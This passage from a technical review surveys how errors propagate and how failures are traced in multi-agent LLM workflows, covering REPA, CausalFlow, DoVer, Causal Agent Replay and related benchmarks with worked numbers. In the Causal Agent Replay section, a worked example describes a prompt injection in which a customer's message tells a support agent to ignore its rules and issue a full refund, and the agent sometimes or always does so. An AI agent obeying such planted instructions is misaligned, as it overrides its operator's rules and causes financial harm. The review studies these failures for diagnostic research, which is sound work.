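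Suppose an error of size 0.8 enters agent 1, which passes on half of any change, so its output changes by 0.40. Agent 2's input receives 90% of that change, or 0.36. Agent 2 also passes on half, so the final output changes by 0.18.

Suppose agent 2 also reads the corrupted source, with a weight of 0.5. The source adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to agent 2's input, raising the total to 0.76, and the final change is 0.38. The second route more than doubles the effect, although neither agent handles errors any worse than before.

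For a large workflow, we can stack the equations for all the steps into one formula for the predicted final change *y*:

*y* = *C* × (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) × *M* × *B* × *z*, where *W* = *M* × *P*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example with two routes |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | Change at the source | 0.8 |
| *B* | How strongly each step reads the source directly | 1 for agent 1, 0.5 for agent 2 |
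| *P* | How strongly each step's output enters the input of each later step (all the *R* weights) | 0.9 from agent 1 to agent 2 |
| *M* | Each step's response | 0.5 for both agents |
| *W* | How strongly a change in one step's output changes the next step's output | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| *I* | Identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is | |
| *L* | Number of arrows on the longest route | 1 |
| *C* | Picks out the final output | Agent 2 |

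The product *M* × *B* × *z* gives the effect of reading the source directly, 0.40 for agent 1 and 0.20 for agent 2. Multiplying by *W* gives the effect that reaches agent 2 through agent 1, 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, so agent 2's total is again 0.38. Each higher power of *W* covers routes that are one arrow longer. The sum stops at *L* because the unrolled graph has no routes longer than that.

Yu and colleagues fit both maps for every step by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights and no negative weights. On new questions, they measure only the change at the source and calculate all later changes. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) had already multiplied link strengths along a chain, but it tracked evaluators' preferences for a style of reasoning rather than errors.

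### Errors that every agent reads

The main experiments used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Yu and colleagues ran six workflows on each of three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B). When they put a factual error into the shared input, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error entered at one agent, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

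The example with two routes shows part of the reason. An error in the shared input reaches later agents both directly and through earlier agents' messages. It also leaves no agent with a correct copy to check against, as the other agents would have if the error had occurred at only one agent.

Qwen3.5-122B had the highest clean accuracy in every configuration but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. The workflow's shape mattered more than the model's strength in at least one comparison. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh, where agents have many connections, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with a feedback loop.

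Anyone comparing two robustness figures should therefore check where the errors entered. A workflow could look several times more fragile than another just because its testers corrupted the shared input.

### The order is right more often than the size

To test REPA's predictions, Yu and colleagues compared it with three regressions that predict the final change directly from the change at the source. The scalar regression multiplies the source change by one number, the diagonal one uses a separate number for each channel, and the direct matrix also lets one channel affect another. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders the test conditions by their final change, where 1 is a perfect order. The average error is the typical gap between predicted and measured change, on the scale from 0 to 1.

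| Measure | Qwen model | REPA | Direct matrix | Diagonal | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| | 9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| | 122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Average error | 14B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| | 9B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| | 122B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

REPA ranks the conditions far better than the other methods do, but it is barely better at predicting the size of the change. Its average error is 0.24, so when it predicts a change of 0.38, the actual change could easily be 0.14 or 0.62.

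Errors in the maps also affect predictions for later agents. If agent 1's output changes by 0.50 instead of the predicted 0.40, the prediction for agent 2 is off by 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. Yu and colleagues derive this relation exactly for any unrolled graph, which helps determine when the order of two predictions is reliable. If each could be wrong by up to 0.2, their order is certain only when they differ by more than 0.4.

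REPA's advantage in ordering may come in large part from its input map, which treats errors in the shared input separately from errors at one agent. Each direct regression pools the faults from every entry point in a workflow, so it predicts the same final change for equally large errors of either kind. Since shared errors do far more damage, separating them could be enough to put many conditions in the right order. A direct regression fitted separately for each entry point would be a fairer comparison. The data for it already exist, because the fitting runs include the final outputs.

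A narrower test found a small benefit from carrying information from step to step. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from a finished run how likely each agent was to be wrong. They compared a version that passed the accumulated risk from agent to agent with one that used only the immediate sender's signs of uncertainty and the messages exchanged.

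In a chain of four agents, accumulating the risk raised the average AUROC for the final answer from 0.631 to 0.655. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a wrong answer a higher risk than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The gain appeared in all nine combinations of dataset and model size. The errors were natural rather than injected, so this result doesn't contradict the REPA results. But the small gain is a reason to want the fairer comparison before attributing the whole jump to 0.84 to the composition.

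### Finding and restoring a disabled agent

The same reasoning can run backwards, from changes at many steps to the step where the problem began. For this, Yu and colleagues use a simpler model that scores each agent 1 if its output lacks the content its role should supply and 0 otherwise. They then subtract the part of each score explained by content missing from earlier agents' outputs. If agent 1 returns nothing useful and agent 2 therefore has nothing to work with, both score 1. With a weight of 0.9 between them, only 0.1 of agent 2's score is left unexplained, so agent 1 is the more likely source.

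In the test, a changed prompt made the first agent return only a placeholder. The method located the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that ignores what each agent receives from earlier ones. It also reduced the false positive rate from 23% to 5%.

However, the disabled agent was the first one every time, so always blaming the first agent would have scored 100%. Finding the cause of a natural failure is harder because the agent at fault usually writes something plausible instead of a placeholder.

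A second experiment disabled one or two agents in different places and allowed each method to restore one agent's original prompt. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the faults and 0.31 after restoring the prompt REPA chose, close to the healthy workflow's 0.32. REPA did better than choosing at random, always restoring the last agent, or restoring the agent with the largest local change. This shows that accounting for earlier agents helps to choose the right agent to restore. But REPA needed a matching healthy run to make its choice, and restoring the original prompt exactly undid the fault. A team whose prompt was badly written from the start has no healthy version to compare with or restore.

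Yu and colleagues also used the responses to decide which agent should receive retrieved documents. Giving the documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. It used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. Relative to giving them to every agent, accuracy was 2 points lower with the 9B model, 4 points higher with the 122B model, and more than 2 points lower with the 14B model. The study did not test giving the documents to a random agent or to the last one, so the saving may come more from choosing a single recipient than from choosing this particular one.

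### Ten domains and a hundred measurements

*ErrPropBench-10*, the benchmark that accompanies REPA, covers ten domains. Seven consist of new questions on subjects such as Roman history, DNA, black holes and blockchain, and three come from existing sets of multi-step questions. Each domain has 100 questions for development, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the ten domains, with a mean of 0.81. It was at least 0.82 in eight of them, so the ordering was usually good. The average error varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.49. For DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the error was 0.02, while for photosynthesis the correlation was 0.82 but the error was 0.39. The 0.02 error may be partly because the final outputs hardly changed, which would make the effect easy to predict.

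REPA's predictions tended to be more accurate in domains where Qwen2.5-14B answered more questions correctly by itself (the correlation between the model's accuracy and REPA's error was −0.55). With only ten domains, though, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. The model's accuracy was 0.25 on both Roman history and DNA, yet REPA's error was 0.32 on one and 0.02 on the other. A team would therefore have to measure REPA's error on its own kind of task.

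Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent. They repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 records for each of six agents and measured how much the estimated response varied between samples. The range of estimates with 100 records was 19% to 24% as wide as with five, and with 150 records it was 16% to 19% as wide.

These figures roughly match the square-root rule for averages, which gives √(5/100) ≈ 0.22 and √(5/150) ≈ 0.18. The choice of 100 is a reasonable compromise between cost and precision rather than a threshold.

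The test also measured a simpler quantity than REPA's maps. It divided the change in an agent's output by the change in its input, where each change is the share of sentences that the two texts do not have in common. A full response map has 16 weights, and the input map of a step with two parents can have 64, for a total of 80. A hundred records may be enough to estimate one average ratio but still leave many of those weights uncertain.

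### When changes do not simply add up

REPA is linear, so doubling an error doubles its predicted effect. But large errors can be easier to notice than small ones. Singh and Pawar asked several models to find planted errors without access to the source documents. The models caught 71% to 98% of the changed percentages, many of which had become obviously implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the changed dollar amounts. In the accounts workflow, a reviewer might miss a change from 460 million to 640 million but catch a change to 46 billion. The larger error would then do less harm, and no single response weight can represent both cases.

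Adding up several routes can also push REPA's prediction off the scale. If three corrupted messages each contribute 0.5, it predicts an input change of 1.5 on a scale that ends at 1. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also unrolls loops but uses a rule that levels off and can't exceed 1. It estimates the probability that a step is wrong as one minus the probability that the step avoids both an error of its own and every error in the messages it receives. For the two contributions of 0.36 and 0.40 in the example, the rule gives 1 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.616 instead of 0.76. Xie and colleagues use a similar rule for the spread of false claims. They replace it with a plain sum only for the early stage, when few agents have adopted the claim and the two results are close. For example, two contributions of 0.05 give 0.0975 under the rule and 0.1 when added.

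In both REPA and PropUQ-MAS, a larger upstream error also can never reduce the predicted trouble downstream if everything else stays fixed. The model by Ganguly and colleagues instead learns two effects for every exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender, and either can be negative. It can therefore represent an agent that corrects a bad message or one that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. It beat PropUQ-MAS by about 0.05 AUROC on average across their experiments. However, the learned effects are associations in recorded runs. The model also needs the receiver's finished output, so it can't predict what an agent will do.

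Multiplying averages can fail even in a simple chain. The three checks in Singh and Pawar's workflow let through 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that agents had reformatted, which the checks then failed to match. Their results also suggest that the checks overlap. Together the three caught 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the 75.4% that the first one caught, so an error that escaped the first check usually escaped the others too. REPA is less exposed to this problem because it fits each agent's response to changes that reached that agent.

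REPA's usefulness depends most on the assumption that an agent's response stays the same when the workflow changes. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, using a four-stage pipeline on 120 arithmetic problems. Each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. They planted a wrong intermediate result at the first stage, then showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later stages.

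With Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was 21% when no later stage received the problem text, 53% when the stage directly after the fault received it, and 60% when two or three stages did. Accuracy without the fault also rose, from 57% to 87%, but the share of it that remained under the fault still increased from 37% to 69%. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, that share fell to 22%, so the improvement came from the problem's content and not from the longer prompt.

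If its maps stayed the same, REPA would predict no improvement from adding the original problem to a stage's input. The problem is the same in the clean and faulted runs, so its change is 0 and adding it doesn't alter the prediction. But the stage's response does change, because the stage can now work out the answer again instead of relying on the bad message, so that response would have to be measured again.

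Yu and colleagues fitted separate maps for each model, workflow and step, and tested them on new questions in the same workflows. They did not try to predict a workflow that had never run, where a calculation would save the most. They also did not test workflows whose structure changes during the run. For example, if an error makes a reviewer ask for a third draft, the faulted run contains a step that has no map in the fitted graph.

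### What the scores depend on

A scoring model produces every number in REPA, so its biases affect both the maps and the measured effects used to test the predictions. Yu and colleagues checked candidate scorers on 200 pairs of outputs, using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as references. The two references agreed well on factual errors (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucination (0.75). The cheaper candidates, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which became the main scorer, reached at most 0.87 agreement with the references on factual errors and 0.60 on hallucination. Judgements of faithfulness varied more with the wording of the prompt and the model.

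This check doesn't cover the older scoring procedure used for the main predictions. The older prompt included information about the injected fault and told the scorer to ignore it as evidence. A scorer given this information may still find similar changes at every step, which would make the steps look more predictable than they are. The rival regressions used the same scores, so this probably affects the 0.84 more than the gap between the methods. Repeating the predictions with a scorer that isn't given information about the fault would show how much it affects the results.

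Like CAIR's influence score, even a perfect score would measure how much the final answer changed, not whether it was wrong. A final change of 0.38 doesn't mean the answer has a 38% chance of being wrong.

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service workflow, adding examples of corrected mistakes to the prompt of one module at a time, either the router that picks the next tool or the module that rewrites the customer's query. Both additions changed the final reply by almost the same amount, with average cosine similarities to the original of 0.837 and 0.839. But the failure score, as judged by another model, rose by 0.243 with the router's examples and fell by 0.191 with the query rewriter's. The improvement was not statistically clear by itself, but the difference between the two was. Before the change, the router's mistakes had contributed most to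 failure, so a ranking by influence would have selected the router for repair, even though adding examples there made failures worse.

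## Replacing steps in runs that have already failed

Restoring a disabled agent was easy in the REPA experiments because Yu and colleagues had kept its original prompt. When a workflow fails by itself, nobody has a working version of the faulty step, so the experimenter has to write one or let the model try again. The experimenter then does the reverse of fault injection by putting the new version into the failed run, rerunning everything after it, and checking whether the run now succeeds.

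### Breaking a good run and rescuing a bad one

Injection tests whether an error at a step would make a successful run fail, while replacement tests whether correcting a step would fix a failed run. The two tests can identify different steps. In the accounts workflow, the writer had the highest vulnerability score, so an error there would do the most damage on average. But suppose one run fails because the extractor reads 460 million as 640 million, and the writer therefore reports growth of 60%. Correcting the extractor's output and rerunning the other two nodes gives the right answer, 15%. Rerunning only the writer doesn't help because its input is still wrong, so the extractor is the step to correct in this run.

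Replacement also starts from real errors, so its results reflect how often each node goes wrong. Based on the expected losses in the earlier example, the calculator would cause about 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, the extractor 20 and the writer 8. If a team could find the right step to correct in each failed run, it could use these counts to decide which node to improve first, without measuring natural error rates separately.

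### CausalFlow and its three corrections per step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, try to correct every step of a failed run except the last. For each step, a language model reads the earlier steps, the step itself and a description of the failure, then proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow puts each correction into the run in turn and reruns all the later steps. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

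CRS = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃),

where *r*₁ is 1 if the run succeeds with the first correction and 0 if it fails, and likewise for the other two. A step that one lucky rerun rescues therefore gets the same score as a step that all three corrections rescue. When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one whose wording is closest to the original.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The main experiments on four benchmarks cost about $85 in API fees, or about 15 cents per repaired run, although a run of ten steps can require 27 corrections and 135 repeated steps.

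| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Repair rate of Self-Refine | Type of rerun in CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 2.9% | Predicted |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 80.3% | Executed |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web search) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 16.7% | Predicted |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions that need browsing) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 3.8% | Predicted |

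In Self-Refine, an older method, a model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it, without looking for the step that caused the error. Self-Refine repaired nearly twice as large a share of failed programs as CausalFlow. A short program is easy to rewrite, so finding the faulty step helps little if the user only wants working code. CausalFlow's repairs changed less of the text, which makes them more useful for learning what went wrong.

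The MBPP counts in the May 2026 version do not add up. The main table lists 947 problems, but its 523 successes and 488 failures total 1,011, and the dataset has 974 problems. If the success count is right and the total is 974, there were 451 failures, which would raise CausalFlow's repair rate to 44.6% on MBPP and make it 44.0% overall. Self-Refine does far better on MBPP with either failure count.

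CausalFlow also had an advantage on the other benchmarks because it worked only on runs already known to have failed, while Self-Refine could turn right answers into wrong ones. On MedBrowseComp, Self-Refine repaired 12 runs, but overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so it must have spoiled about 19 right answers. A team using CausalFlow on live tasks would first need a way to tell which runs had failed.

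CausalFlow requires the agent to record its work as separate, labelled steps. On GSM8K, this format lowered accuracy to 75.0%, from 88.1% for an ordinary single answer, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

Bonagiri and colleagues executed the corrected runs only on MBPP, where they could run the programs against tests. On the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model read the corrected run and predicted whether it would end in the right answer. One passage in the appendix describes the GSM8K reruns as deterministic, but the sections on experimental set-up and running time describe predictions. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each browsing benchmark and agreed with the model in 20 of 22 clear cases on one and 25 of 29 on the other. However, reading a predicted run can't show which pages a new search would have returned.

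In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should support the claim with an executed rerun or an estimator tested against such reruns. Only the 201 MBPP repairs might meet the requirement for an executed rerun.

### Why late steps attract blame

A correction can make a failed run succeed by supplying the answer, even at a step that made no mistake. In the failed accounts run, the calculator worked correctly from the figures it received. If a corrector with access to the right answer changes the calculator's output from 60% to 15%, the writer reports 15% and the run succeeds. The calculator then gets a responsibility score of 1, the same as the extractor.

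Replacing a step can fix a failed run more easily when the step is closer to the end, because fewer later steps can undo the change. CausalFlow does not score the last step, where inserting the answer would always work, but the step before it may already contain the whole answer.

CausalFlow's repair prompt includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues left the answer out, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp, but did not fall on the maths and programming tasks. The answer may have legitimately helped the model identify which search had gone wrong, but it may also have leaked into the corrected steps.

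One common remedy is to blame the earliest step whose correction would rescue the run. The labels in *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, follow this definition, although human annotators chose the step by reading the logs. In the accounts run, this rule correctly identifies the extractor rather than the calculator. But a corrector with access to the answer can insert it early. If a planner had run before the extractor, a "corrected" plan that stated the true revenue would also rescue the run, and the rule would identify the planner instead.

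A better safeguard is to allow only corrections that a competent agent could have made from the information available at that step. A competent agent could not get 15% from 400 and 640, so the calculator would no longer be a candidate. The extractor would remain one because the report it was given contained the right figure.

The way researchers label failures can also put the blame on late steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle requests from airline and retail customers. In three of their five sets of failed runs, always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, no action had made failure unavoidable before the agent gave up, so by convention the label marked the point where it gave up.

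They also replayed 596 failures to look for a decisive action, one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained one. In those 66, the decisive action tended to fall in the middle of the run, and the best rule based only on position was little better than chance at finding it. The share of failures with a decisive action ranged from 0% for one agent on airline tasks to 87.4% for another on telecom tasks. How often a failure can be clearly traced to one step may therefore depend on the system.

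### DoVer and reruns from a saved state

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restores failed runs and lets the agents continue from an edited message. Most of its tests used Magentic-One, whose orchestrator often drops one plan and starts another. A language model divides the run into *trials*, one for each plan, and guesses which step went wrong in each trial. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or an instruction the orchestrator gave to another agent. DoVer restores the state saved before the edited message and runs the agents from there, three times for each edit.

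The first three task sets below mostly involve finding information on the web. GSMPlus consists of maths problems, attempted by agents running on a different framework, AG2. A guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. The rest count as partly confirmed or inconclusive.

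| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Guess confirmed | Guess refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

These recovery rates, 18% to 28% on the web tasks and 49% on GSMPlus, are percentages of trials, not tasks. The GAIA tasks from Who&When had four edited trials each on average, so the share of tasks with at least one successful rerun was probably higher than 17.6%. Some reruns may also have succeeded by chance rather than because of the edit, since there were no unedited reruns for comparison.

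Refuting a guess about the cause of a failure is useful because developers can then look elsewhere. In one run, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened it. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and the task still failed after it did. Someone who had only read the log might have accepted the model's explanation.

Many guesses were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. When DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, the agent scrolled down one page because it had no tool for going straight to the end. Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer could then solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. If editing a step doesn't rescue the run, that therefore doesn't rule out that step as the cause of the failure, since the agent may have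 been unable to carry out the correction.

Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticise the final answer, one adapted from Self-Refine, on the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. Neither rescued any of them. This is the opposite of the MBPP result, probably because a model can rewrite a short program using what it already knows, but it can't supply a fact that the agents never found. To find it, the agents have to go back to an earlier point and search again.

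Different edits could fix the same failed run. In one failure, the orchestrator tried four plans, and each went wrong in a different way. One plan was to scroll through a page to find the target, and the next was to use a calendar. Fixing either might have been enough, so labeling a single step as responsible would leave out other valid repairs.

### Drawing the same decision again

Replacing a step with a *fresh sample* avoids the problem of a corrector that has access to the answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool, CAR, that keeps the recorded steps before a chosen point, resamples the next decision from the same model, and runs the agent to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. The difference from the original run is the effect of resampling that step.

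In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the mistake when it decided to pay. Suppose the agent decides to pay 30% of the time, whatever the lookup returns, and always calls the refund tool after that decision.

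| Step drawn again | Share of reruns with a wrong refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 0.70 |
| Decide whether to pay | 30% | 0.70 |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup has a large effect even though it was correct, because resampling it also makes the agent decide again. CAR therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. Here it is the decision to pay, since resampling any later step can no longer save the run.

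The rule's result can change with the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of reconsidering when it calls the refund tool. With 20 reruns, about one would avoid the refund, and a typical bootstrap interval would still include zero. With 100 reruns, about five would avoid it and the interval would exclude zero, so CAR would attribute the failure to the tool call. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent such small late effects from deciding the result.

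Fresh samples also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the agent always obeys the instruction hidden in the message, every rerun ends in a refund, and no step appears to have an effect. CAR has other operations for this, which force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model. Removing the hidden instruction would show its effect, but the user has to think of trying it.

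Shah tested the estimates on artificial workflows with a known cause, which is a sensible check but doesn't show how well the estimates work on real agents. The demonstrations also used mock tools. With real tools, a rerun might send a second refund without reversing the first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out a related problem with repairing only the text that an agent sees. If the original error has already changed a database, the corrected text no longer matches it. To measure the error's full effect, the experimenter has to restart from before the change or correct the database as well.

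### Two steps that fail together

Changing one step at a time can give misleading scores when nodes back each other up. Suppose two searchers look for the same company filing in different archives, and the writer needs only one copy. The answer is wrong only if both searchers return nothing, so injecting one fault at a time gives each a vulnerability score of 0. In a failed run where both returned nothing, correcting either searcher rescues the run, so each gets a rescue score of 1.

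The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, considers both faults together. It adds the faults one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Added by searcher A's fault | Added by searcher B's fault |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two values add up to 1, the total loss when a right answer becomes a wrong one. The vulnerability scores add up to 0, and the rescue scores add up to 2.

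Now suppose the searchers look for two different documents and the writer needs both. Either fault alone ruins the answer, so each searcher has a vulnerability score of 1. If both fail, correcting only one doesn't help, so each rescue score is 0. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each, so the single-step scores are still useful for showing whether a team has to fix one searcher or both.

Whether redundant searchers need a verifier depends on how often they fail on the same task. If each fails on 5% of tasks and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.25%. If they always fail on the same tasks, for example because a company name is misspelt, both fail on 5%, twenty times as many. Methods that inject one fault at a time, such as Sherlock, would give both searchers a score of 0 in either case.

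CAR estimates Shapley values by keeping some recorded steps, redrawing the others and measuring how often the run fails. Shah tested this on an artificial workflow that fails only if two of its three steps both go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.30² = 0.91. The exact Shapley values would then be 0.455 for each of the two and 0 for the third. CAR's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Redrawing one step at a time and rerunning everything after it would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70 for the two steps, which add up to 1.61 rather than 0.91.

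The number of combinations doubles with every step, reaching 1,024 for a run of ten steps, so CAR samples random orders instead of trying every combination. Even 100 orders, with 20 runs for each combination along the way, would take 22,000 runs to explain a single failure. Some combinations are also unnatural because their steps don't match. If CAR draws the extractor's output again but keeps the calculator's recorded 60%, the writer may receive a growth rate that doesn't follow from the figures. Most teams would find it more practical to test single steps first and then try pairs that use the same source or do the same job.

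### Injected faults as training data

Reruns take time, so researchers have also used their results to train models that find the responsible step from the log alone. For *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems. In each successful run, they corrupted randomly chosen steps one at a time, rerunning what followed, until a corrupted run failed. They then labelled the corrupted step as the cause. In each failed run, a language model with access to the right solution corrected each step in turn from the beginning, and the researchers labelled the earliest step whose correction made the run succeed. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

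They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on these examples. The model received one reward for naming the right agent and another for naming the right step. A guess one step away received about 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away about 14%.

The trained model did much better on Who&When, which has 126 shorter runs from automatically built agent teams and 58 longer runs from Magentic-One. Without access to the correct answers, training raised its step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the shorter runs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. Nobody planted the failures in Who&When, so the training helped with natural errors as well as injected ones.

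The labels depend on how carefully the experimenter reruns the workflow. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a later benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), criticizes AgenTracer for regenerating the whole run, because the steps before the injected fault may also change and one of those changes could have caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting a fault. Labels from AgenTracer's corrections have another weakness, since the language model that made the corrections knew the solution and could have rescued a run by leaking part of it.

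### How well models now read failed runs

In 2025, step accuracy on Who&When was 14.2%. Shah and Bonagiri et al. still cited this figure, exactly or rounded, in mid-2026 as evidence that log reading works poorly, but it is now out of date. By October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* had reported that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs and 35.7% of the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.0% and 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so a single run changes each score on the longer runs by almost four points.

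*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.0% on all 184 runs for its system, DuoTrace. DuoTrace learns what normal runs look like and picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. It then passes those steps and their immediate context to an existing method based on a language model, which scored 41.9% without this filter. On the longer runs, the combination reached only 31.0%, compared with 41.4% for FAMAS, which replays tasks and compares which actions appear in failed and successful runs.

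Current methods therefore find the labelled step about half the time overall, and less often in long runs. Guessing by position alone does much worse. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the shorter runs, and always naming the last is right in about 12% of the longer ones. The best original result on the longer runs was lower, at 8.8%. Scores still depend heavily on the models, prompts and runs, as the lower figures in *ReCast* show.

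Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. In the DoVer study, Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the labelled step doubtful in 14. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the doubtful runs and 53% of the others.

In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 307 failures of workflows built on two commercial platforms. A language model read each failed run and listed a few suspect nodes. The researchers then replaced each suspect's output with a corrected one, reran the workflow, and identified the cause as the earliest node whose correction made the run succeed. Adding the reruns raised the accuracy of identifying the cause from 46.3% to 65.8%.

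They also measured how much knowing the cause of a failure helps to repair it. Automatic repair fixed 16.3% of the failures when given only the failed run and the workflow's configuration, 34.9% when also given the failing node, and 66.8% when given both the node and the reason for the failure. Across the same three conditions, the share of previously successful tasks that failed after the repair fell from 13.9% to 8.4% to 2.8%.

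## Telling the effect of a fault from the randomness of a rerun

When a failed run succeeds after a repair, the cause may be the repair or simply another try. The same uncertainty arises when an experimenter injects a fault into a successful run and the rerun fails. Suppose the accounts workflow has a 70% chance of answering a certain question correctly. A rerun without the fault would fail 30% of the time, so one failed rerun is weak evidence that the fault changed the result.

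A workflow's overall accuracy doesn't show how often a plain rerun changes the result. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks. It succeeded in 68% of the runs, but it solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. With this spread, a plain rerun would turn at most about 9% of successes into failures, rather than the overall failure rate of 32%.

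Web tasks can be much less stable. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on such tasks three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. If someone had injected a fault into one of those runs and the rerun had failed, the failure would have been very weak evidence that the fault caused it.

### A control rerun from the same point

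To separate the effect of a fault from the randomness of a rerun, an experimenter can compare the faulted reruns with control reruns. For each control rerun, the experimenter restores the run to the same step, keeps that step's recorded output and reruns everything after it. After many reruns of each kind, the difference between the two failure rates estimates the effect of the fault.

Suppose each arm has 20 reruns, of which 6 fail without the fault and 13 fail with it. The failure rates are 0.30 and 0.65, so the estimated effect is 0.35. Its standard error is

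√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.148,

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.64. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, puts the chance of a gap this large in either direction at 5.6% if the fault has no effect. Twenty reruns per arm are therefore borderline for showing that this fault does any harm, even though it seems to double the failure rate. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side would take about 170 reruns per arm.

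About six of the 13 failures would have happened without the fault, but the comparison can't show which ones. If the fault never turns a failing run into a successful one, it caused about seven of the 13.

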